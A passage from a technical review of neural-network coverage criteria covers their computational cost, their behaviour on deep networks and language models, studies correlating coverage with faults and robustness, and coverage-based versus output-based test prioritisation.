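
### How the cost grows

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out general formulas for the computation that coverage criteria need, before choosing which criteria to try on language models. The table gives four of these formulas in simplified form, leaving out the computation for running the network. Here $s$ is the number of tests, $r$ the number of training inputs, $m$ the number of neurons, $e$ the number of connections between neurons, and $n_i$ the number of neurons in layer $i$.

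| Criterion | Time grows with | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | $sm$ | $m$ |
| Multisection coverage | $skm+rm$ | $(k+2)m$ |
| NLC | $s\sum_i n_i^2$ | $\sum_i n_i^2$ |
| Sign-sign coverage | $s(s-1)m^2$ | $m+e$ |

NLC's memory use grows faster with network width than with depth. Doubling the number of layers doubles the sum of the squared layer widths, while doubling the width of every layer quadruples it. ResNet-152 has three times as many layers as ResNet-50 with the same range of widths, and its matrices would still need only about 263 megabytes.

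Two of the formulas seem to overestimate the running time. A program can calculate which section contains an activation with a subtraction and a division, so it doesn't have to check all $k$ sections. In the timings by Yuan and colleagues, multisection coverage took less than four times as long as neuron coverage.

For sign-sign coverage, Ren and colleagues multiply the number of steps needed to check which neurons changed sign by the number needed to check that only one neuron in the layer did. A program can run these checks one after the other, so the steps should be added instead, and the total should grow with $s^2m$. For 10,000 images and 27,560 neurons, this is about 1.4 trillion sign comparisons, which is feasible on a graphics processor. Yuan and colleagues left the criterion out because they concluded from a preliminary study that it was computationally infeasible on modern networks.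 A better program might compute the score, but the score would still be close to zero for ordinary photographs.

The $rm$ term for multisection coverage comes from profiling the training images, which boundary and strong activation coverage also require. On ImageNet, profiling requires running more than a million images through the network to prepare for a test suite of 5,000. The tester has to repeat the profiling whenever retraining changes the weights.

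### Limits of constraint solving

Generating a test by solving constraints takes far more computation than calculating a coverage score. Sun and colleagues ran their linear programmes on fully connected networks with at most five hidden layers and 400 neurons. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that further investigation was needed to determine whether the approach would scale to networks of practical size.

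Ma and colleagues also listed the sizes of the networks that had been formally verified by then. A verifier tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some region. One early method had handled a network of six neurons, and Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, had verified networks with eight layers and 300 ReLU neurons. Ma and colleagues considered a practical network to have at least 100,000 neurons.

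A verifier may have to consider many on/off combinations of neurons, and 300 ReLU neurons allow up to $2^{300}$. The test generator fixes the combination in advance and solves a single linear programme, but for a target near the output of VGG-16, that programme would have over 11,000 times as many variables as the largest one Sun and colleagues timed.

The constraints would contain about 15 billion coefficients, one for each multiplication in the convolutional layers. Once the on-off combination is fixed, a tester could eliminate the neuron variables by writing each neuron's value as a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values. The number of variables would then be manageable, but a neuron deep in the network depends on much of the image. Storing a coefficient for every pair of pixel value and neuron would take about 8 terabytes.

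### Whether the score still separates test suites

The number of top-k patterns stops being a useful score as networks grow. On the LeNets, many digits shared a top-1 pattern, but on VGG-19 and ResNet-50 nearly every photograph had its own pattern, so the score was close to the number of photographs, which a tester could count without running the network.

Yuan and colleagues made 100,000 noisy copies of 100 CIFAR-10 images. With $k=10$ on ResNet-50, these copies added 100,000 patterns, while the 10,000 original test images added 10,000, so a suite based on 100 pictures scored ten times as high as one with 10,000 different pictures. Raising $k$ to 50 removed the saturation on this network, but the noisy copies still added more patterns (1,823) than the test set (1,034). On the ImageNet version of ResNet-50, almost every image still had its own pattern at $k=50$.

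Neuron coverage loses information for a different reason. At a threshold of 0.25, neither the test images nor the noisy copies added to the coverage from the training images on any of the three ImageNet networks. At 0.75, coverage on ResNet-50 rose by 0.13 percentage points with the test images and by 0.38 with the larger noisy set. The noisy set scored higher even though it was less varied.

Cluster coverage needs a new distance threshold for each network. Yuan and colleagues found that a threshold of 10 could separate test suites on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. On ImageNet, the same threshold was so small that every image started a new cluster and coverage merely counted images, so they had to use thresholds 100 times as large.

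NLC has no such setting and doesn't saturate, but its values can't be compared between networks. Larger activations give larger covariances, so the score depends on the scale of a network's activations as well as on the variety of the tests. The CIFAR-10 test images raised NLC by 1.03 on ResNet-50, 0.61 on MobileNetV2 and 404 on VGG-16, the shallowest of the three. Nothing suggests that they tested VGG-16 about 400 times as thoroughly as ResNet-50. A developer who replaces VGG-16 with ResNet-50 therefore can't keep the old score as a target.

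### What depth changes

A deeper network has more layers for the tester to choose from. Criteria that combine all the layers avoid this choice, but they give the most weight to the layers with the most neurons. The first convolutional layer of LeNet-1 has four of the network's 52 neurons, or 8%. In ResNet-50, the first layer has 64 of the 26,560 convolutional maps, or 0.24%, while the last ten convolutional layers have 42%. A test suite could therefore miss half of the first layer's maps and lose only about 0.1 percentage points of coverage.

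Skip connections also complicate criteria that follow connections from layer to layer. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and a signal can pass through or around each one, which makes $2^{16}=65{,}536$ routes of different lengths. A path criterion that takes one neuron from every layer includes only the route through all the blocks. Adding the skip connections would make the criterion match the network more closely but lengthen an already enormous list of paths.

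Depth also affects generators that use gradients. The derivative of a deep neuron with respect to the image is a product of matrices, one for each layer between them:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}=J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_1$$

If each layer shrank the gradient to 80% of its size, 1.4% would remain after 19 layers and about 0.001% after 50. A residual block with output $F(x)+x$ has the Jacobian $I+J_F$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_F$ is the Jacobian of $F$. Part of the gradient therefore bypasses $F$ unchanged, even if the neurons inside the block are off and $J_F$ is zero.

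The gradient a generator follows is exact only until some neuron switches on or off. A deeper network usually has more neurons that a step can switch, so the generator may need smaller steps, and more of them, to reach its target. This matters more than a small gradient, which the generator can rescale before each step.

The number of derivatives a method needs can also make it impractical. Ma and colleagues could not get one of their four attacks, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, to run on either ImageNet network, and suspected that the data and networks were too large. This attack uses derivatives to find pixels that raise the score of one class and lower the others. A table of derivatives for every pixel value and class has 7,840 entries for an MNIST digit and about 150 million for an ImageNet photograph.

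None of these comparisons varies depth alone. The three LeNets differ in width as well as depth, and VGG-19 and ResNet-50 also differ in skip connections, batch normalisation and how the tool counts their neurons. A better experiment would run the same images through ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which differ only in their number of blocks. Testing the 18- and 34-layer networks that He and colleagues trained with and without skip connections would help separate the effect of those connections from the effect of depth.

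Even then, a single score for the whole network could mislead. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raises the number of convolutional maps from 26,560 to 75,712, and most of the new ones are in the stage where maps measure 14 by 14. That stage's share of the maps rises from 39% to 74%. If its maps were easier to cover than the others, the overall score would rise with depth even if coverage stayed the same at every stage. The experiment should therefore report coverage separately for each stage.

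### The networks researchers study

In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues found LeNet in 50 studies, VGG in 44 and ResNet in 41, with many studies using more than one. LeNet, the most common choice, is a family of networks from the 1990s, and the versions used in these experiments have at most a few hundred neurons.

The count for ResNet probably overstates how much is known about deep networks, since ResNets vary widely in size. Xie and colleagues used a 20-layer ResNet for the small CIFAR-10 images and ResNet-50 for ImageNet photographs. Results also depend on the dataset. Yuan and colleagues could compute every criterion they compared for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet two versions of surprise coverage failed for a network with almost the same layers.

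### Neuron coverage on language models

Ren and colleagues applied seven criteria to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They treated the outputs of each layer's main components as neurons and averaged each neuron's value over the words of a text, as image tools do over a feature map. At a threshold of 0.25, ordinary texts covered 100% of the neurons in BERT (110 million weights), 99.1% in T5 (220 million) and 96.6% in Llama 2 (7 billion). At 0.75, the figures were 83.0%, 70.1% and 37.1%, so saturation was worst in the smallest model. They conclude that the criteria work about equally well at all three sizes. But the models also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

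Coverage depended more on variety in the texts than on errors. On average, adding adversarial texts raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding altered texts that the model still classified correctly. Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a text generator. Random changes produced 1,589 adversarial texts out of 10,000, compared with 1,604 when neuron coverage guided the changes and 2,045 when neuron, boundary and strong activation coverage were combined. The gain of 15 texts from neuron coverage could easily be due to chance, but the gain of 456 from the combination is unlikely to be. The combined version took about four and a half minutes on classification tasks but more than two hours on translation and summarisation, where the models were larger and the outputs longer.

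## Experiments on whether higher coverage finds more faults

A coverage score is worth computing only if test suites with higher scores tend to find more faults. Ma and colleagues offered evidence for this in 2018, on networks as large as ResNet-50. They measured their DeepGauge criteria on ordinary test images, added an equal number of adversarial examples, and measured again. Nearly every score rose. With examples from the basic iterative method, an attack that alters the pixels in many small steps, boundary coverage on ResNet-50 went from 4.1% to 11.5%. (They call this an increase of 280%, but 11.5 is 2.8 times 4.1, so the increase is 180%.)

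They reasoned that adversarial examples expose defects, so if a coverage score rises when a suite includes them, the score reflects the suite's ability to find defects. In the same experiment, neuron coverage hardly changed at any of the four thresholds they tried, which they counted against that criterion. They also warned that higher coverage does not necessarily mean finding new defects, in ordinary software or in networks.

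### The effect of doubling a suite

The adversarial examples doubled the ImageNet suites from 5,000 to 10,000 images, and adding images can never lower these coverage scores. A fair comparison would have added 5,000 ordinary photographs to a second copy of the original suite and checked whether its score rose less.

That comparison is missing, but it is possible to work out the most it could have shown. If a fraction $p$ of ordinary photographs meets an obligation, the chance that at least one of $n$ photographs meets it is $1-(1-p)^n$. For twice as many photographs,

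$$1-(1-p)^{2n}=\big[1-(1-p)^n\big]\big[1+(1-p)^n\big]\le 2\big[1-(1-p)^n\big]$$

Doubling the size of a test suite by adding photographs from the same source can at most double its score on average. The table compares that limit with the scores after each attack.

| Criterion and network | Ordinary images | Limit after doubling | With fast gradient sign examples | With basic iterative examples | With Carlini–Wagner examples |
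|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, VGG-19 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Boundary, ResNet-50 | 4.1% | 8.2% | 6.9% | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| Strong activation, VGG-19 | 4.6% | 9.2% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Strong activation, ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 13.1% | 5.4% |

The basic iterative examples exceed the limit on both networks, so the size of the suite can't be the whole explanation. The Carlini–Wagner results suggest that the size of the changes to the inputs also matters. Ma and colleagues call this attack arguably the most effective at fooling networks with small changes, yet it raised boundary coverage on VGG-19 by only 0.1 percentage points. If the score depended on the number of errors, it should have risen about as much as with the other attacks, unless far fewer of the Carlini–Wagner examples fooled the network.

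Ma and colleagues suggest that the smaller alterations disturb the network's internal behaviour less. If so, the score depends on how strongly an attack alters the images, not on whether the network misclassifies them. Yuan and colleagues later found support for this when they raised strong activation coverage with altered images that the network still classified correctly.

The LeNet results are weaker still. With 60,000 training digits, strong activation coverage should be about 14% by chance for 10,000 ordinary test digits and 25% for 20,000. LeNet-5's coverage was 14.9% before the adversarial examples were added and between 14.9% and 23.5% afterward. Adding 10,000 new ordinary digits might therefore have raised coverage more than any of the four attacks did.

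Suite size can also make coverage and errors correlate when they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of images and, independently, a random image has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting any given obligation. Suites of 100, 500 and 1,000 images then contain about 5, 25 and 50 errors and reach about 10%, 39% and 63% coverage, which is a perfect rank correlation. Comparing suites of equal size avoids this problem. In their survey, Guo and colleagues list nine studies that added error-revealing inputs to a growing suite and five that kept the size fixed.

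### Ordinary images that the network misclassifies

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues challenged the early evidence. According to Guo and colleagues, Li's group argued that high-coverage tests found errors because the generators searched for adversarial examples, not because the criteria were good. In experiments on ordinary images, Li's group found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified images in it. They described these experiments as initial, so the result is a reason for caution but does not refute the early evidence on its own.

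*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises their explanation. The criteria may be too coarse for adversarial examples, which turn up in almost every region of activations, and too fine for natural errors, which are sparse compared with the number of regions. With 10,000 sections per neuron, ResNet-50 has about 941 million sections. If it misclassifies one photograph in four, a suite of 5,000 photographs contains about 1,250 errors, so there is little reason to expect another error just because a new photograph reaches a new section.

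The second half of this explanation fits multisection coverage much better than neuron coverage, which has only one obligation per neuron. Neuron coverage's failure to track natural errors would need a different explanation, such as early saturation.

### Raising neuron coverage deliberately

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, changed neuron coverage on purpose and measured what happened to the tests. Ordinary attacks barely affect neuron coverage, so they added a term to two of them, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the program looks for the alteration $\delta$ to image $x$ that minimises

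$$\alpha\,L\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)+\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty+\lambda\sum_l D\big(a_l(x+\delta),U\big)$$

The first term is low when the network $h$ no longer gives the correct label $y$, and the second is low when no pixel changes much. The third term, which is new, measures how unequal the activations $a_l$ in each chosen layer are, using their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution $U$. A large $\lambda$ therefore pushes the program to activate neurons with low activations.

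Harel-Canada and colleagues built 2,095 test suites for eight networks: four small ones for MNIST, a 56-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet for CIFAR-10, and two that predict steering angles. Each suite started from 100 images, split evenly among the classes, so size could not affect the comparison. The researchers then correlated neuron coverage at four thresholds with three properties of the suites.

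The first property was the share of images that fooled the network. The second was naturalness, which they measured with two scores developed for image generators. The third was how evenly the network's predictions spread over the classes. If a fraction $p_c$ of the predictions goes to class $c$, and there are $S$ classes, the evenness is

$$E=-\frac{1}{\ln S}\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

This is 1 when every class receives the same number of predictions, and 0.78 when one of ten classes receives half of them and the other nine share the rest equally.

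| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Evenness of predictions | 3 | 21 | 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising neuron coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test suite. Their results are strong evidence that neuron coverage is a poor goal to add to an attack. When $\lambda$, the weight the attack gives to neuron coverage, was 0, an average of 65% of the images fooled the network. This fell to 53% with $\lambda$ at 1 and to 35% with $\lambda$ at 100,000.

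It is less clear that coverage itself causes the harm. The new term competes with the attack, so evening out the activations makes the program less likely to fool the network. An unrelated goal, such as making the picture greener, would probably lower the success rate too. Pei and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in DeepXplore, where the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, not a cause, and they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

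Harel-Canada and colleagues' results also look different on deep networks. On the ResNet and the DenseNet, 11 of the 16 correlations between coverage and successful attacks were positive, compared with 12 of 48 on the other six networks. For the ResNet at thresholds above 0, five of the six correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59. The table's first column omits these because the study counted only correlations of at least 0.7 as strong. On the DenseNet, however, the positive correlations never exceeded 0.20, so depth alone doesn't make neuron coverage a good guide to successful attacks.

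The strongest negative correlation, −0.83, also came from the DenseNet, at a threshold of 0. At that threshold, the original images already covered 96.46% of the neurons, and the new term never raised coverage by more than 0.06% in relative terms. Because coverage barely changed, this correlation is weak evidence about what happens when coverage rises.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing against gradient attacks

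In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Shenao Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer, with projected gradient descent. Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to more datasets and networks in 2022. Guo and colleagues report that projected gradient descent was better at finding errors.

The attack is therefore the better choice for a tester who wants as many adversarial examples as possible. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the attack follows gradients while DeepHunter changes images at random. DeepHunter would probably find fewer adversarial examples than the attack even with a perfect coverage criterion.

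A better experiment would run the same fuzzer with and without coverage guidance. Guo and colleagues found only eight studies that examined how coverage guidance affects a generator, compared with 36 that counted the tests or errors a generator produced. They think the question has not been studied enough.

### Coverage and robustness on 100 networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test suites. They trained 25 networks from the LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time, which gave 100 networks in total. The deepest was ResNet-101. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

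They measured robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter its label, so a higher score means a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input, so a lower constant is better. To compare these measures with coverage, they used Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of networks. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on both measures and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties,

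$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The correlation $\tau$ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.29 to −0.16, so the network with higher coverage was less robust in 58% to 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, multisection coverage, top-k coverage and likelihood-based surprise also had negative correlations with the CLEVER score, and only strong activation coverage had a weak positive one.

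The weakest of these correlations may be due to chance. With 56 independent networks, a $\tau$ of at least 0.18 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 20. Chance could produce such values more often with the 56 MNIST networks, because each group of four shares an architecture and most of its training data.

The bigger limitation is that Dong and colleagues used the same test set for every network trained on a dataset. This is like running one test suite on 100 programs and checking whether the programs with higher code coverage have fewer bugs. The result would help a buyer choose between programs, but it would not help a tester choose between two suites for one program. The study is therefore good evidence against treating high coverage as a sign of a robust network, but it provides little evidence on whether a suite with higher coverage finds more faults.

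In the same experiment, neuron coverage, multisection coverage, top-k coverage and both versions of surprise were positively correlated with one another. Boundary and strong activation coverage were correlated with each other but not positively with the rest. A tester who computes all of these criteria therefore has fewer independent pieces of evidence than scores.

### Faults inserted on purpose

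Mutants, which contain deliberately inserted faults, resemble ordinary bugs more closely than misclassified images do, because many misclassified images can share one cause. A test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it exposes. In 2020, Jahangirova and Tonella compared this score with coverage on suites containing different proportions of errors. Guo and colleagues report that the mutation score was more sensitive to a suite's ability to detect errors than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy was.

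This suggests that a developer who is able to use mutants should prefer them to either kind of coverage. But coverage may still be useful even though it is less sensitive than a mutation score, and the artificial faults may not resemble the mistakes developers make.

Training time is also an obstacle for deep networks. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights misclassify different images, so a tester must train each mutant several times to be sure that the inserted fault explains a difference. Dong and colleagues needed 15 hours on a graphics processor to train one ResNet-101. At that rate, training 100 mutants ten times each would take 15,000 hours.

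### Suites of equal size

In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020; journal version 2024), a group led by Ming Yan removed the effect of suite size by keeping the number of images fixed while varying the proportion of adversarial examples. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, surprise coverage rose with that proportion, but coverage under criteria based on individual neurons' outputs did not.

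This result is better evidence than the DeepGauge comparison because a larger test suite can't explain it. It still depends on adversarial examples, so surprise coverage might reflect the unusual activations that attacks produce rather than the errors themselves.

*Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined natural errors, separating those on images like the training set from those on unfamiliar kinds of images. Guo and colleagues reported that surprise coverage was again a better indicator of natural errors than criteria based on neuron outputs. Its advantage in Ming Yan's experiment therefore probably wasn't just due to the use of attacks.

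*NPC*, the 2022 paper on critical decision paths, reported nearly the opposite result. Its experiments used six test suites with different numbers of natural errors and six with different numbers of adversarial examples. Neuron coverage and multisection coverage increased with the number of natural errors, but distance-based surprise coverage did not change with that number.

| Experiment | Errors in the suites | Criteria based on neuron outputs | Surprise coverage |
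|---|---|---|---|
| Ming Yan's group | Adversarial | No positive correlation | Positive correlation |
| Wang's group | Natural | Weaker indicator | Better indicator |
| *NPC* | Natural | Neuron and multisection coverage rose | Distance version did not respond |

Different settings may explain the conflicting results, since surprise coverage is sensitive to the choice of layer and bucket limits. Results also depend on the network. On AlexNet, most criteria in the *NPC* experiments changed irregularly as errors increased, although structure-based path coverage still rose. The two path criteria were the most consistent overall, but their designers ran the comparison, so an independent group should repeat it.

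Zenghui Zhou and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Neuron Coverage Metrics* (2025), used metamorphic testing, which needs no labels. A metamorphic relation specifies how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. For example, rotating a photograph of a cat by two degrees should not change its label. The violation rate is the share of tests that break the relation:

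$$\mathrm{VR}(T)=\frac{|\{x\in T : \text{the outputs for } x \text{ and its changed copy break the relation}\}|}{|T|}$$

Guo and colleagues report that some criteria correlated with this rate, but the correlations were not consistent across suite sizes, relations and datasets. A developer therefore could not rely on a correlation found on one dataset when testing a network on another.

Part of this instability may occur because coverage grows with the size of the test suite and the violation rate doesn't. If a network breaks the relation on 5% of images, the violation rate is about 5% for a suite of 100 images or 1,000. Mixing suites of different sizes would then hide a real connection between coverage and errors, whereas in studies that count errors it creates a false connection. The violation rate also leaves out images that the network misclassifies in the same way before and after the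 change.

### Coverage and the number of classes

Ming Yan's group also built test suites of equal size from different numbers of classes. Neuron coverage and multisection coverage rose with the number of classes, especially when there were few classes, while surprise coverage and boundary coverage showed little correlation with that number. Wang and colleagues found similar results. As Guo and colleagues note, the earlier criteria are not easily sensitive to both errors and diversity.

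Pei and colleagues measured how much the sets of neurons activated by two images overlap in LeNet-5. Two images of the same digit together activate about 94 different neurons, or 35% of the network, while two images of different digits activate about 122, or 46%. Adding images from a new class therefore increases coverage by activating neurons that images from the other classes rarely activate, but a suite that already includes every class can't gain coverage this way.

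*NCCR* (2025) reports similar groupings on LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. It concludes that neuron coverage naturally differs between classes, so blindly raising the score is unreasonable. This fits the results of Harel-Canada and colleagues, who found that some labels naturally have higher neuron coverage and that raising coverage pushed the altered images towards those labels.

A fair experiment therefore has to fix the number of images per class as well as the size of the suites. Suppose a network mostly confuses cats with dogs. If a researcher replaces correctly classified images of all ten classes with misclassified cats and dogs, the suite contains more errors but fewer images of the other eight classes. Neuron coverage might fall for that reason alone, which could hide any connection between coverage and errors.

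A coverage score that mainly reflects the number of classes is of little use to testers, who can get the same information by counting the labels, without recording neuron activations.

### What coverage should predict

Defenders of coverage testing have three main replies to these results. One is that adversarial examples are a poor way to judge coverage criteria, because they are rare in normal use and attacks can produce them almost anywhere. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) makes the same point against the early studies that supported coverage. A criterion that responds to unrealistic adversarial inputs may not be able to find faults using natural inputs.

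This reply weakens the negative results of Harel-Canada's and Shenao Yan's groups, who judged tests by how well they fooled the network. But it also rules out the DeepGauge comparison as evidence for coverage, and the adversarial half of the evidence for surprise coverage. It doesn't apply to the experiments by Li's and Wang's groups, which used natural errors and also found that neuron-based criteria did poorly.

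Another reply is that coverage measures the breadth of testing, not the density of faults. Kim and colleagues argued in 2026 that a test can trigger a bug while covering very little, though their experiment with mutants was too small to be conclusive. A suite with 500 nearly identical errors contains more errors than a varied suite with 50, but all 500 may have the same cause. On this view, coverage should not be compared with the number of errors or the violation rate, so the negative results with equal-sized suites are weaker evidence against coverage than they seem.

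The reply is reasonable, but it implies that a broader suite should reveal more distinct faults, and researchers can test this. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* groups misclassified images that probably share a cause into clusters, then compares coverage with the number of clusters instead of the number of images. Mutants also represent separate faults, so Jahangirova and Tonella's result remains a problem for neuron coverage even if breadth is what matters.

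The case for high coverage of ordinary code doesn't depend on a correlation with the number of faults found, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that researchers have failed to find a correlation between code coverage and defect detection too, and that developers still use code coverage to find untested lines. Neuron coverage offers a similar guarantee only at a threshold of 0, where almost any test suite reaches full coverage. A ReLU neuron that never activates always outputs zero, so no test can reveal a fault in its outgoing weights. At a higher threshold, a neuron counted as uncovered may still have passed on a signal in every test.

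*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a further objection to the argument from breadth. High coverage implies that the tests exercised many of the features a network learned, but this may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. If a network for reading traffic signs trained only on daytime photographs, it may have no neuron that responds to headlights on a wet road. A suite of daytime photographs could then activate every neuron without revealing that the network fails at night, because a criterion based only on the network's neurons cannot account for features the network never learned.

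Better criteria may still succeed where neuron coverage failed. Most of the negative results concern neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria, so they don't rule out path coverage or a better version of surprise coverage. Some criteria have also received less scrutiny. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) notes that earlier evaluations had left out MC/DC-style coverage. Its tool, DNNCov, computes that criterion alongside neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria, so testers can compare them on the same test suite.

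*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) claims to have falsified the experiments of Li and colleagues. It measures which combinations of values appear in the input data and treats this as equivalent to measuring a network's input layer. Even if that coverage predicts errors, the claim goes too far, because Li and colleagues tested criteria for the neurons inside a network, and a result about its inputs can't show that those criteria work. If anything, the result is a reason to examine the images before the neurons.

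## Experiments on selecting tests and retraining with coverage

Unlabelled images are plentiful but expensive to label. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries spent about nine years labelling ImageNet. A developer who has collected 100,000 new photographs and can pay to label 1,000 of them has to decide which ones. Test prioritisation ranks all the images, with the likely failures first. Test selection picks a fixed number of images, and test minimisation looks for a small suite that keeps some property of the full one, such as its coverage. Coverage can guide all three because it needs no labels, but it helps find failures only if an image's coverage is related to whether the network gets that image wrong.

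### Scoring an order of tests

Researchers usually score an order by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which counts every misclassified image as a separate fault. If there are $N$ images, the network misclassifies $M$ of them, and $o_i$ is the position of the $i$-th misclassified image in the order, then

$$\mathrm{APFD}=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}o_i}{NM}+\frac{1}{2N}$$

Suppose there are five images, A to E, and the network misclassifies B and D.

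| Order | Positions of B and D | APFD |
|---|---|---|
| B, D, A, C, E | 1 and 2 | 0.8 |
| B, A, D, C, E | 1 and 3 | 0.7 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 and 4 | 0.5 |
| A, C, E, B, D | 4 and 5 | 0.2 |

A random order scores 0.5 on average, and reversing an order changes its score from $s$ to $1-s$. If the network misclassifies a fraction $e$ of the images, the best possible score is $1-e/2$, so scores for networks with different error rates are not directly comparable. Feng and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the score so that the best order gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

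### Why most images tie

The total method, the simplest way to rank images by coverage, computes each image's coverage separately and puts the highest first. Under many criteria, nearly all images tie. For example, any image whose neuron activations stay within the training ranges gets a multisection coverage of $1/k$. Similarly, every image has $k$ neurons in the top $k$ of each layer and fills at most one bucket of surprise coverage.

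Strong activation coverage counts the neurons that an image pushes past their training maximum, and most images tie at zero. Feng and colleagues counted 258 neurons in LeNet-5. With 60,000 training digits, an ordinary test digit should push an average of $258/60{,}001\approx0.004$ neurons past their maximum, so more than 99% of digits should cover none. Neuron coverage separates images better because some images activate more neurons than others.

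The additional method tries to avoid ties by repeatedly choosing the image that covers the most new obligations. It stops being useful once the chosen images cover everything the full suite covers. The table shows when Feng and colleagues found this happened for LeNet-5 on the 10,000 MNIST test digits.

| Criterion | Images needed to match the full suite | Time to rank | Rescaled APFD |
|---|---|---|---|
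| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 22 | 4 s | 0.384 |
| Strong activation coverage | 35 | 9 s | 0.639 |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 86 | 11 s | 0.023 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 531 | 1,177 s | 0.658 |
| Multisection coverage, $k=1{,}000$ | 8,814 | 34,045 s | 0.599 |

The score of 0.023 for top-1 coverage is suspicious. After the first 86 digits, the other 9,914 tie, and ordering them randomly should give a score close to 0.5. The low score means that nearly all the misclassified digits came at the end, so something other than chance probably decided the order of the tied images. Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison with their own code in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, and top-1 coverage scored 0.4975.

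The multisection result is more informative. Digits chosen by that criterion kept covering new sections for 8,814 digits, so ties can't explain its score. The order took nine and a half hours to compute and was only slightly better than random.

The 22 digits also show the risk of minimising a test suite by coverage. They match the neuron coverage of all 10,000, but LeNet-5 classifies more than 98% of digits correctly, so a typical set of 22 would include fewer than 0.5 misclassified digits on average. A developer who kept only those 22 would maintain the same neuron coverage but probably lose almost every misclassified digit in the full suite.

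### Ranking by the output alone

DeepGini ignores the internal neurons. It uses only the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$ that the network assigns to the $C$ classes for image $x$:

$$\mathrm{Gini}(x)=1-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c^2$$

DeepGini scores an image by the probability that two labels drawn at random from the network's output distribution differ. An output of (0.5, 0.5) scores $1-(0.25+0.25)=0.5$ and an output of (0.9, 0.1) scores $1-(0.81+0.01)=0.18$, so the tester would label the first image sooner. The score is highest when all classes are equally probable. On the MNIST digits in the table above, DeepGini reached a rescaled APFD of 0.984 in 0.45 seconds.

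Its weakness is that it ranks confident mistakes low. If the network outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the second class is correct, the score is only 0.02, so the image goes near the end of the list.

Simpler scores use the same output probabilities as DeepGini, such as one minus the highest probability, or the margin between the two highest. With two classes, all of these scores rank inputs in the same order because each depends only on the highest probability. The rankings can differ with three classes. For example, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same highest probability, but the second is more uncertain according to DeepGini and the first is more uncertain according to the margin. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference in practice between DeepGini and the simplest of these scores.

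*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019), by Wei Ma and colleagues, supports the same approach. It reports that choosing images by the network's uncertainty triggers misclassifications more effectively than choosing them by their diversity. Its measure of uncertainty includes how much the predictions vary when the tester randomly switches off neurons, a technique called dropout.

### Comparisons from 2022 and 2026

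Weiss and Tonella trained 100 networks for each dataset, so that the results would not depend on one lucky training run, and compared 39 ways of ranking tests. They also replaced the adversarial examples in the DeepGini experiments with corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes tends to leave two classes with similar probabilities, which makes the image easy for DeepGini to find. The table gives some of their APFD scores as percentages. The mixed sets contain both ordinary and corrupted images.

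| Method | MNIST | MNIST, mixed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6 | 45.0 | 48.6 | 46.5 |
| Multisection coverage, $k=2$ | 41.0 | 29.8 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| Strong activation coverage | 51.3 | 70.4 | 50.3 | 49.9 |
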